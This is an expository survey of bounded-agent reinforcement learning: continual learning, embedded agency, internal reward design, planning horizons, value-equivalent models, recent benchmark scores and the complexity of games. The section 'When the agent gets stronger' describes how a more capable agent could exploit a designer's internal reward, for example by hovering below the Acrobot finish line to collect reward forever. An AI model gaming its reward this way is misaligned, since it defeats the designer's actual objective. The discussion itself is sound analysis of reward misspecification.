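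Instead of tracking, a small agent can specialise in a few situations and do badly in the rest. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) studies a decision-maker with limited memory who must learn which of many possible states the world is in. If memory grows faster than the number of states, the best achievable loss falls to zero. Otherwise, as the number of states grows, the decision-maker effectively ignores almost all of them. Tracking is better than specialising when the agent stays in one kind of situation long enough to learn about it and then moves on to another.

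### Forgetting under a computational limit

Continual learning is the field that studies agents that learn throughout a long life. Researchers have often tested it by giving a network one task after another and checking whether it can still do the early ones. Saurabh Kumar and colleagues proposed a different standard in 2023, in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their account, the agent should maximise its average reward over the long run, subject to a limit on computation:

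$$\max_\pi\; \bar r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{computation per step}\le C$$

Without the limit $C$, an agent could store everything it had seen and recompute its beliefs at every step, so it would never have to choose between keeping old knowledge and gaining new knowledge. With the limit, forgetting is a fault only if it reduces later reward.

Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between two floors and can store only one floor plan. Each time it changes floors, it can replace the plan, but it then gets no work done for two days while it learns the new one. Or it can keep a compromise plan that lets it do half its work on either floor. If it stays 50 days on each floor, replacing the plan is better, because it gets 48 useful days out of 50. If it moves every three days, replacing the plan leaves only one useful day in three, so the compromise is better. The two options are equal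 when it stays four days. But if the robot were tested on the first floor after moving to the second and learning its plan, with no chance to relearn the first, the compromise plan would score better however long the stays were.

An agent also earns no extra average reward for having stopped changing. The limited predictor of Wen and colleagues, described earlier, takes the same approach and keeps revising its estimate of a drifting quantity for as long as it runs.

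### What it means never to stop learning

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan criticise three dogmas, the second of which is that learning means finding a solution. They would rather treat learning as adaptation and judge agents by whether they keep improving. But an agent can keep changing at random without learning, so the idea needs a definition.

In 2023, David Abel and colleagues formally defined continual learning problems in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. The definition starts from a chosen set of basic behaviours, such as all fixed policies. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it behaves exactly like one member of this set. Otherwise, it is still searching among them. A problem calls for continual learning if the best agents never stop learning in this sense.

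Whether an agent counts as still learning depends on which behaviours are chosen as basic. If the basic behaviours in the Black and White problem are the constant predictions, a tracking agent never stops learning. If they also include the rule "predict 94 per cent for the last colour seen", an agent that follows this rule counts as having stopped learning from the start, even though its predictions change every time it crosses into the other half.

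Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, ask what it could mean for a limited agent to converge. In an MDP, one can check whether the agent's behaviour in each state of the environment has stopped changing. But a limited agent, and often its designer, has no access to those states. Abel and colleagues therefore describe the agent by its own internal states, which include its memory, weights and everything else about it. A bounded agent has

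- a finite set of internal states;
- a state in which it starts;
- a policy that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each internal state;
- an update function that gives its next internal state from the current one, its last action and its new observation.

"On the Convergence of Bounded Agents" offers two definitions of convergence. Under the first, an agent has converged when the smallest number of internal states that could produce its behaviour from now on can't fall any further. A program with a million weights that will always turn left needs only one state, and a program that will alternate between left and right needs two. Under the second, an agent has converged if its performance can change only when its internal state changes. A can-collecting robot with a fixed rule hasn't converged in this sense if people in the office are gradually giving up canned drinks,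 because it performs worse each time it returns to the same internal state.

By these definitions, a tracking agent can converge even though its predictions never settle, because the way it changes them does settle. On a real computer, the Black and White agent's number $w$ has finitely many possible values, so the minimum number of states the agent needs is a finite whole number. That minimum can only fall, so it must eventually stop changing, and the agent then meets the first definition. If performance means average loss over an endless future, it is the same whatever the current value of $w$, so the agent meets the second definition too.

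### An agent inside its environment

Experiments on continual learning usually impose a limit on the agent's storage, network size, energy or information. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) objects that such limits can be ad hoc. A limit on information is also hard to measure or enforce outside simple mathematical examples. And since larger networks have driven much of the progress in machine learning, a theory that rules them out may not be very useful. The paper instead looks for a setting in which every agent is limited, whatever its size.

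They build on the idea of embedded agency. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two kinds of agent. An agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it and work out the consequences of every course of action. If it is uncertain, it can list every way the environment might be. An agent that is part of its environment can't do any of this in a straightforward way. A fully detailed model of the environment would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would be as large as the agent itself. The true environment is therefore usually missing from the possibilities the agent considers. This is a problem for the Thompson sampling guarantees discussed earlier, which assume that the true environment is drawn from the agent's beliefs.

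Lewandowski and colleagues turn this into a formal model. Their environment has two properties:

- It can simulate any algorithm.
- The same local rule governs every part of it, and what happens in one place depends only on its neighbourhood.

An example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. People have built working computers out of patterns in this grid. In such an environment, an agent is a finite region that receives observations and produces actions at its boundary, and the environment's rules carry out its computations. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that this agent is equivalent to an agent that has internal memory and sees only part of the state of an infinite environment.

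This limit arises because a finite region has a finite number of configurations. A region of 10 cells, for example, has only 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Without new input from outside, it must return to an earlier configuration within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself forever. A larger region takes longer to repeat, but every finite region has sequences of behaviour it can't produce.

Demski and Garrabrant describe what embedded agents cannot do, but their account doesn't imply that such agents should keep adapting. Lewandowski and colleagues reach that conclusion by changing the objective.

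### Interactivity

Their objective, *interactivity*, measures how much an agent's past helps to predict its future behaviour:

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

$K$ is algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a sequence, and the future covers the next $T$ steps of observations and actions. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero, because a very short program can produce its future with or without the past. An agent that acts on coin tosses also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. An agent scores highly only if its behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible interactivity depends on the agent's capacity.

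They propose as a "thesis" that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, and call this speculative. But an agent that stores a random string of 1,000 bits and recites it over and over never learns anything, yet it scores nearly 1,000, because describing its next 1,000 bits takes about 1,000 bits without the past and very few with it.

The version they use in practice avoids this problem. Algorithmic complexity generally can't be computed, so they replace it with the errors of the agent's own predictor. They run the agent forward in a model, once with a predictor that keeps learning and once with a frozen copy. The score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning predictor's. If the frozen copy makes errors of 1, 2 and 3 and the learning predictor makes errors of 1, 1 and 1, the score is 14 − 3 = 11. An agent that recites a string its predictor already knows scores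 zero.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. The second claim follows almost directly from the definition. If the predictor stops learning, it is identical to its frozen copy, so the score is zero. If only the policy stops changing, the predictor can eventually learn all it can about the resulting behaviour, and further learning then gains nothing. The theorem therefore seems to be weak evidence for the big world hypothesis, because it shows that an agent rewarded for learning has to keep learning, but not that an agent rewarded for collecting cans would have to.

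The experiment tests which networks can meet this demand. The agent observes only its own actions, so the task has no outside environment. A linear predictor forecasts the agent's behaviour, and a deep neural network chooses actions that the predictor can't yet forecast but can learn to. Lewandowski and colleagues compared a deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by one table of weights after another, with a network that uses ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component that replaces negative numbers with zero.

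The nonlinear network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure. The linear network sustained its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave. At any moment a linear rule could predict this wave, but the rule had to keep changing. Adding units to each layer raised the linear network's interactivity slightly, and adding layers raised it a lot. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear network suffered from a loss of plasticity, in which networks that have trained for a long time become worse at learning new things. Linear methods had avoided this problem in earlier studies.

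The predictor was linear, which may favour a policy whose behaviour a linear rule can follow, so the result doesn't show that linear networks are better learners in general. Extra layers change how quickly a linear network's behaviour can shift during training. They don't let it represent anything new, because multiplying by several tables in a row is the same as multiplying by a single one. The experiment therefore shows that a greater capacity to adapt, rather than a richer policy class, raised the score.

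The experiment also still has some explicit limits, since Lewandowski and colleagues had to choose the number of layers and units. Such choices are somewhat arbitrary in any experiment. They are less arbitrary for a designer with a particular machine, because its memory and speed are part of the problem, as with Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter.

### Is a tracking agent just one fixed program?

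The most serious objection to this view is that a tracking agent never changes its program. In the Black and White problem, the program adds $\alpha(s-y)$ to $w$ after every look, no matter how long it has been running. Abel and colleagues note more generally that everything an agent does to change itself can be part of one fixed update function. They say this covers every agent anyone has implemented without access to random bits, including DQN and MuZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go without being told the rules. The search for the best tracking agent is then a search for the best program that the machine can run, which is the goal of bounded optimality, and that search has an end point.

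One possible reply comes from Koop, who describes tracking as converging quickly to a solution that is best for now and rejects only the idea of a single solution for all situations. On this reading, the program may stay the same while its current policy keeps changing. This distinction matters for both training and testing. The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires step sizes whose squares have a finite sum, which rules out the constant step size that cut the loss from 0.69 to 0.24. The usual practice of freezing a program after training and then testing it would also hide the advantage of tracking. If the Black and White agent were frozen just after it had seen black three times, it would go on predicting black with 94 per cent confidence, and its loss would be about 1.45 per look, about twice that of a constant prediction of 50 per cent.

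The definition of continual learning supports a similar reply. Whether an agent has stopped learning depends on which behaviours count as settled, and it is often useful to count fixed policies as settled but not learning algorithms. A defender of bounded optimality can accept this, since it doesn't imply that "still learning" describes the best program better than "already found".

One could also reply that the agent has to keep improving its own way of learning, because nobody knows the best program in advance. IDBD does this by adjusting the step size. But IDBD is itself a fixed rule with a constant μ that someone has to choose, and a method for adjusting μ would need constants of its own. The designer eventually has to leave some rule fixed, just as reasoning about how to reason has to stop at some level.

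If a machine has finitely many possible programs, one of them will achieve the highest interactivity over a lifetime. An optimal program therefore still exists, even though the agent's objective depends on its own predictor and changes as the predictor learns.

The objection therefore seems right about the standard of success. Tracking doesn't replace the idea of a best program, and its supporters don't need it to. They claim that good programs for small agents in large, temporally coherent worlds keep changing their policies. Bounded optimality alone doesn't imply this, since a program that never learns can also satisfy its definition. The claim can also be false in some cases. The Black and White agent should settle if its looks are independent of each other, and the cleaning robot should settle on a compromise if it changes floors every three days.

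## Giving a limited agent a different reward

A tracking agent keeps changing its policy, but it still maximises the reward its designer gives it. Designers usually use their own objective as the reward. Sorg and colleagues argue that this is often a mistake when the agent is limited, because an agent that can't work out how to achieve the objective may come closer to it by pursuing something else. Similarly, a piano teacher who wants a child to play well in a year's time might give the child a star for each day of practice.

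### Six types of agent

Sorg and colleagues treat the internal reward as another setting the designer chooses, like the learning rate or the number of steps the agent plans ahead. This gives six types of agent.

| | Usual settings | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximises the designer's objective | A | B | C |
| maximises the best available internal reward | D | E | F |

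Each move to the right or down the table gives the designer more options and takes none away, so the agent can't get worse. E is the best agent that the designer can actually build, and Sorg and colleagues call it boundedly optimal. C and F should do equally well, because an agent without limits can maximise the designer's objective directly. (Sorg and colleagues state this conjecture for E and F, but their reason supports it for C and F.)

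Their main claim is that E is often strictly better than B. Finding the best settings is usually intractable, so their experiments compare A with an approximation of D.

### A bird that plans too few steps ahead

In the first experiment, the foraging bird lives in three dead-end corridors, each three squares long and joined at the left. A worm sits at the right end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears in one of the other two. The bird sees everything and learns how its actions work, but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. Walking from the end of one corridor to the end of the furthest one takes six moves. The bird needs a seventh step to eat and an eighth for the reward to register, so with a planning depth of 8 it can always foresee its next meal.

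If the bird plans only three steps ahead and the worm is six squares away, all its actions look equally good and it chooses at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore gave it the internal reward

$$\beta_E\,[\text{the bird has just eaten}] + \beta_c\left(1-\frac1c\right)$$

The bracket is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this situation. The bonus is zero for an action taken one step ago and 90 per cent of the full bonus for one taken ten steps ago, so the bird tends to go where it hasn't been lately. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights $\beta_E$ and $\beta_c$ separately at each depth from 0 to 9, and tested the result in 200 runs of 200,000 steps.

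At depth 0 the bird ignores rewards and moves at random, so no reward can help it. From depth 8 upward, a reward only for eating produced the best possible behaviour. The bonus helped greatly at the depths in between, and at some of them it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

### A bird that can't see the worm

The bird in the second experiment can plan any number of steps ahead, but it sees the worm only when they are on the same square. It also can't tell from its observations which corridors it has already checked.

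| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | 116,000 |
| moves at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| best internal reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| keeps track of where the worm may be | 0.1153 | 8.7 |

A bird that is rewarded only for eating does far worse than one that moves at random, probably because of how it learns. It assumes that an action it has never tried will leave it where it is. At first it wanders at random, until it finds and eats a worm. It then plans to return to the one place where it has found food. But the new worm is always in another corridor, and stays there until the bird eats it. Each failed visit lowers the bird's estimate of the chance of finding food in the first corridor, but never to zero, and the bird knows of no other way to get food. It therefore keeps going in and out of an empty corridor. Its score amounts to fewer than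 two worms in 200,000 steps, which fits this explanation.

The bonus gets the bird out of the corridor because actions the bird has just taken earn little. The best internal reward weighted the bonus almost seven times as heavily as eating.

However, the bonus depends on a record of when the bird last took each action in each situation. This record is a form of memory that the other bird's decisions don't use. A single bit of memory helped so much in the two identical-looking rooms that part of the improvement here may come from memory instead of the changed goal. A fairer test would let both birds observe the record but give only one of them a bonus.

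### Wrong models and coarse approximations

In the next two experiments, the bird's model is wrong in one part of its world. In the first, the bird can't tell which square it is in when it enters a dark room two squares long. Its model predicts that entering on one side will sometimes bring it out on the other. When rewarded only for eating, the bird repeatedly enters the room and comes out on the side where it went in. In the second, a fan blows the bird away from the worm, but in the bird's model, its movements don't depend on where the worm is. The bird therefore tries to push past the fan, although walking around it would be quicker.

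The internal reward now combines a reward for eating, a penalty for being where the model has recently made wrong predictions, and a bonus, which fades with experience, for rarely tried actions. Without the bonus, the penalty could keep the bird from exploring enough to learn a good model.

| Reward | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, fan |
|---|---|---|
| none (random movement) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
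| eating only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| weights tuned for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| weights tuned for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| best agent that takes the detour | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The weights tuned for one world worked almost as well in the other, and so did a rounded version of them. This is encouraging, but the two worlds are very similar.

The fifth experiment uses Acrobot, a standard test problem in which a two-part arm with a motor only at its middle joint must swing its tip above a line. The designer wants the agent to finish 50 runs in as few steps as possible, so the usual reward is −1 per step. The agent uses Q-learning with an approximation that divides each angle and speed into intervals. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped at every resolution except the coarsest, which had two intervals per variable. From many starting points, changing the reward helped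 more than changing the resolution. This partly answers the objection that the earlier experiments compared the internal reward only with an agent whose other settings were untuned.

### Rewards for drinking and opening boxes

The idea of searching for the best internal reward comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They take an evolutionary view, in which the designer's objective is an animal's fitness. A reward function is optimal for a given agent if learning with it leads to the highest average fitness over all the environments the agent might be born into.

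In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, food is in one corner of a grid and water is in another. The agent's fitness rises by 1 on each step when it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. They tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every function that did better than the best reward based only on eating also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04. With much larger penalties, the agent drank so often that it didn't eat enough.

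Q-learning would eventually discover the value of water without this penalty, because the agent's observations meet the conditions of the convergence theorem, but the agent has only a limited lifetime in which to learn. The need to drink is the same in every environment, so it can go into the reward, while the agent learns for itself where the water is.

In another simulation, the agent finds food by opening boxes, but for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps the boxes are empty. The best of about 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes for its own sake. An agent with this reward practised during the first half of its life and could eat as soon as food appeared, while an agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn to open boxes. Real animals also seem to have such motives. Singh and colleagues mention in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that hungry rats sometimes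 prefer exploring an unfamiliar space to eating.

### Planning less far ahead

A designer can also change what an agent maximises by giving it a lower discount factor, which puts less weight on distant rewards. This saves computation. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that it can also improve the agent's decisions when the agent has learned its model from limited data.

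Suppose we know the rewards but not how actions lead from one state to another. If the agent plans with a discount factor of γ = 0, it takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so only one policy can be optimal unless there are ties. As γ rises, the number of policies that might be optimal never falls. With 10 states and two actions, this number is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when γ is close enough to 1, unless every state offers the highest reward. A lower γ therefore leaves fewer policies that could look best by luck, which reduces estimation error.

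If the designer judges the result with a higher discount factor, $\gamma_{eval}$, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{eval}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{eval})(1-\gamma)}+\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that might be optimal. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, and the second is the loss from relying on an inaccurate model. More data reduces only the second, so the best γ rises with $n$.

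The bound explains the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to its size. With 10 states, two actions, $\gamma_{eval}$ = 0.99 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is lowest at γ = 0.9 only when $n$ is about 11,000, and even then it allows a loss of 95 points out of a possible 100.

The effect appears with much less data in simulations. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size and let the agent learn from 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. The best γ rose with the amount of data but averaged only about 0.4 to 0.65. This corresponds to looking two or three steps ahead, compared with about 100 steps for the designer's own discount factor of 0.99.

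In these environments, each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice probably fade quickly and looking ahead helps little. The can-collecting robot, by contrast, would lose nearly two points by planning with a γ below two thirds, even with a perfect model. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, examines which features of the rewards and transitions limit this loss when the model is accurate.

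The designer can use the data to choose γ. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned with a model learned from two parts, and evaluated the plan with a model learned from the third. Choosing γ this way came close to the best fixed value at every amount of data, although the method can be biased when data are scarce. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lets the agent learn a separate planning horizon for each state, depending on how much error its model builds up around that state.

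Limited computation can have the same effect as limited data. Jiang and colleagues also tested a program that had an accurate model but could only sample possible futures. It did best when it looked a moderate number of steps ahead, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

### A model that is accurate where it matters

If a small model has to be wrong somewhere, its errors should fall where they do little harm. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this idea a precise form using the Bellman update for a policy π:

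$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r+\gamma v(s')\bigr]$$

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for every combination of a policy and a value function from those sets. Arumugam and colleagues measure the error of their simplified environments in a similar way, and here too the designer has to choose which policies and value functions matter.

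Grimm and colleagues illustrate the principle with three states, which we can call home, left and right. The agent earns a point whenever it arrives at home, including when it stays there. It always goes home from the other two states, so its only real decision is whether to press button A or button B at home. Its model has one adjustable number per button and must give home and right the same probability, so it can't represent the true probabilities for A.

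| | A: home | A: left | A: right | B: home | B: left | B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true probabilities | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| best fit to observed transitions | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| best fit to values | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Button A is better, averaging 0.71 points per step to B's 0.63. Fitting a model the usual way, by making the observed transitions as likely as possible, makes B look better here. Fitting the model to values gives the right choice, because only the chance of staying at home affects the reward. The resulting model is completely wrong about how often A leads left, but this error doesn't reduce the reward.

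In experiments, Grimm and colleagues limited the model's size by making all transitions pass through a small number of intermediate groups of states. In a grid of four rooms and a ball-catching game, models fitted to the values of randomly generated policies led to better decisions than the usual models in every comparison, and the difference was greatest for small models. The approach also did better in a pole-balancing task that used neural networks.

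A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), requires only that the model give the right long-run value for each policy, which leaves more models to choose from.

A model fitted to one task may be useless for another. If the designer in the example started rewarding visits to the left state instead, A would still be the better button. An agent using the model fitted to values would now choose B, while one using the usual model would choose A.

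### What a good reward costs to find

Finding a good internal reward can take far more computation than using it. In the simulation with food and water, testing each of the 3,240 reward functions for one lifetime takes 243 million steps, and Singh and colleagues had to repeat this for different environments and learning settings. Sorg and colleagues also searched by running the agent in its environment. A designer who can run that many trials could instead use them to search directly for a good policy.

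One reply is that a reward can be much simpler than a policy. The foraging bird's reward has only two or three weights, while a policy must specify an action for every situation. A reward can also work in several environments that require different policies, as the reward for drinking does. The designer can then search once and use the result for many agents, as the mail sorter's designer does for many letters.

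Another approach is to let the agent improve its reward during its life. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) describes an algorithm that does this by adjusting the reward's weights in small steps. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) reports that the algorithm's computation per step is proportional to what the agent already uses. This takes less computation than trying every reward, but the agent could have used that computation for planning. The small steps can also stop at a reward that is better than similar rewards but not the best overall.

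Designers can sometimes derive a good reward from theory instead of searching for one. Sorg shows that a bonus proportional to uncertainty leads an agent to explore efficiently when it can track its uncertainty but can't plan well enough to reduce it. No such result exists for most other limitations, and *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* still calls computing the optimal reward a big challenge.

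### When the agent gets stronger

A reward that suits a weak agent may misdirect a stronger one. The experiments don't test this, because Sorg and colleagues chose new weights for each planning depth. The good results at depth 8 therefore don't show that a reward chosen for depth 3 would be safe for the deeper planner.

Their best rewards are somewhat concerning. The bird that can't see the worm gets 0.147 points for eating, but a bonus of 0.89 for an action it hasn't taken for ten steps. A bird that maximised the sum of these rewards more skilfully might put more effort into varying its actions than into eating.

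In Acrobot, the best internal reward was about $h-0.1$ per step, where $h$ is the height of the tip on a scale from −1 to 1, and the tip must reach a line at 0.5 to finish. An agent that could keep the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 would earn positive reward forever without finishing. Sutton and Barto's chess program fails in the same way when it captures pieces but loses the game. The Q-learning agent did well with this reward, perhaps because it wasn't skilful enough to exploit it.

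*Potential-based shaping* avoids this problem. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In Acrobot, where $\gamma$ is 1, the designer could keep the usual −1 per step and add the change in height. The added rewards would sum to the final height minus the starting height, so hovering below the line would only lose points.

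But shaping can't help every limited agent. The bird in the dark room already finds the best plan according to its wrong model, and a shaping reward wouldn't change which plan is best in that model, so the bird would still enter the room. Sorg shows that even the best shaping reward is suboptimal for some agents and environments. When such an agent improves, the designer has to search for a new reward or let the agent keep adjusting the old one.

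## Does more capacity bring the optimal policy within reach?

The foraging bird needed its bonus only while it planned fewer than eight steps ahead. Designers may likewise be able to drop the other replacements for the optimal policy once their agents are powerful enough. On this view, the optimal policy is still the right target because growing computing power will eventually bring it within reach. Supporters of the big world hypothesis expect agents to remain too small to reach it however much they grow, partly because the world contains other agents that are growing too.

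*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* gives reasons for both expectations. Huh and colleagues, who proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, give three reasons why large networks should arrive at the same model of reality. A network that has to do more tasks has fewer ways to do all of them. Bigger networks also overlap more in what they can represent, so they are more likely to find the same best representation if there is one. Finally, networks tend towards simple explanations of their data, which narrows the possibilities further as they grow.

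Javed and Sutton argue that sensors and other agents improve along with computers. Smartphone cameras can now generate more data in a week than OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3. Nearly random moves are enough to simulate a beginner at Go, but simulating the program AlphaZero requires a model of everything it has learned.

The point about sensors seems weaker than the one about rivals, since an agent can ignore detail that doesn't affect its reward but can't ignore a stronger rival. The platonic hypothesis also leaves out a step, because an agent with an accurate model of the world still has to work out what to do, as chess programs do even though they have always had a perfect model of chess.

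### How fast fixed tests have fallen

The best evidence for the first side is how quickly AI systems have mastered tests designed to be very hard. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover.

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% |
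| | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, corrected problem set | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | best at launch, March 2026 | 0.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |

The two middle scores in mathematics come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last one to 98 per cent. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems, but this access doesn't seem to explain the rise, at least up to GPT-5.4 Pro. That model solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55 per cent of the ones it had not seen.

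The first two scores come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), and the third comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All three use a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

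ARC Prize varied how much the model reasons before it acts as well.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model had only its notes, more reasoning brought smaller and smaller gains from medium effort upward. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, it scored over 96 per cent even at the lowest effort. Memory therefore made more difference than computation per decision. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues got about 99 per cent on the public games by having older models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what they saw. They reported this score themselves,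 after rerunning low-scoring games with another model and keeping the better result. Even so, some of the recent progress on these games probably came from using models better rather than making them larger.

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (November 2026) reported that ARC Prize had confirmed a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but did not say which harness was used.

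### What a perfect score leaves open

A score of 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 means that a player finished every level in no more actions than a typical person who completed it on first seeing the game. Astra, with its reasoning preserved and effort at the maximum, used on average 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than this human baseline, so the baseline is far from the optimal policy. Nobody has published the smallest possible number of actions, which would depend on what the player already knows about the rules.

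The tests also stay the same while the models improve. An ARC game doesn't become harder because Astra has learned to play it, whereas a warehouse manager's competitors change their prices in response to the manager's. ARC Prize describes its games as deterministic and closed-ended, with a tightly bounded format, and says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

TecStudio relays users' complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra repeats steps in loops during long tasks. These are second-hand anecdotes, but the model also failed to improve on its predecessor in an index of coding ability. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such systems, predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published the day that model came out. The scores are strong evidence against the view that fixed tests of this kind would stay difficult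 for long. But they don't show how far the models are from optimal behaviour, even in the tests.

### Checkers, chess and Go

In board games, a player plays perfectly, or follows an optimal policy, if it always gets the best result it can guarantee against every opponent.

The table compares the number of legal positions in three games with the number of arithmetic operations used to train xAI's language model Grok 4 in 2025. Public estimates put the latter at about 5 × 10²⁶, the largest known figure for a training run at the time.

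| Game | Legal positions | Operations per position | Perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1,000,000 | known from the starting position |
| chess | 5 × 10⁴⁴ | 10⁻¹⁸ | known with up to seven pieces |
| Go | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴⁴ | known only on much smaller boards |

A training run a thousand times larger would hardly affect the comparison for chess and Go. But solving a game doesn't require examining every position. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues worked on checkers from 1989 to 2007 and proved that perfect play leads to a draw. To show that a player can at least draw, one needs only a single good reply to each of the opponent's moves and can ignore the positions that other replies would lead to. The proof took only about 10¹⁴ calculations, roughly the number of positions raised to the power 0.68.

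If the same power held for chess, solving it would take about 10³⁰ positions. At a thousand operations per position, that is two million times the computation that went into Grok 4, which is far beyond current machines but not obviously beyond all future ones. For Go, the same rough extrapolation gives 10¹¹⁶ positions, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

A large number of positions doesn't always make a game hard. In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from heaps, and a short rule, known since 1901, gives the perfect move for heaps of any size. Nobody has found such a rule for chess or Go. In the early 1980s, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved for chess, and J. M. Robson for Go and checkers, that the time needed to find perfect moves grows exponentially with the size of the board in the worst case, so no fast rule can work on boards of every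 size. A compact program could still exist for the ordinary board, so more capacity could lead to perfect Go, but only if the game has a great deal of structure that nobody has yet found.

### When the agent can't see the state

Both players in these games see the whole board. When part of the state is hidden, even small problems can become intractable. Existing methods can find an optimal policy for an ordinary MDP in time that grows only moderately with the number of states and actions. But if the agent can't see the whole state, its best action may depend on everything it has observed. A robot that hears one of two sounds at each step could have heard any of about a million sequences after 20 steps, and each might require a different action.

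Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning a fixed number of steps ahead with hidden states is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists think no fast method exists for PSPACE-hard problems.

The proof turns a logical puzzle, a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, into a planning problem. The environment picks one condition without revealing it to the agent. The agent and the environment then take turns setting the variables, the environment at random, and the agent earns a reward if the hidden condition holds at the end. Because the agent doesn't know which condition was picked, it can be sure of the reward only if it has a strategy that satisfies all of them, whatever the random values are. A planner that always found the optimal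 policy could therefore decide whether such a strategy exists, and deciding this is a standard PSPACE-hard problem.

Faster computers help little when the work of planning grows exponentially with the number of steps. If an agent searches ahead through two possible actions and two possible observations per step, each further step multiplies the work by four, so a machine a thousand times faster can look only about five steps further.

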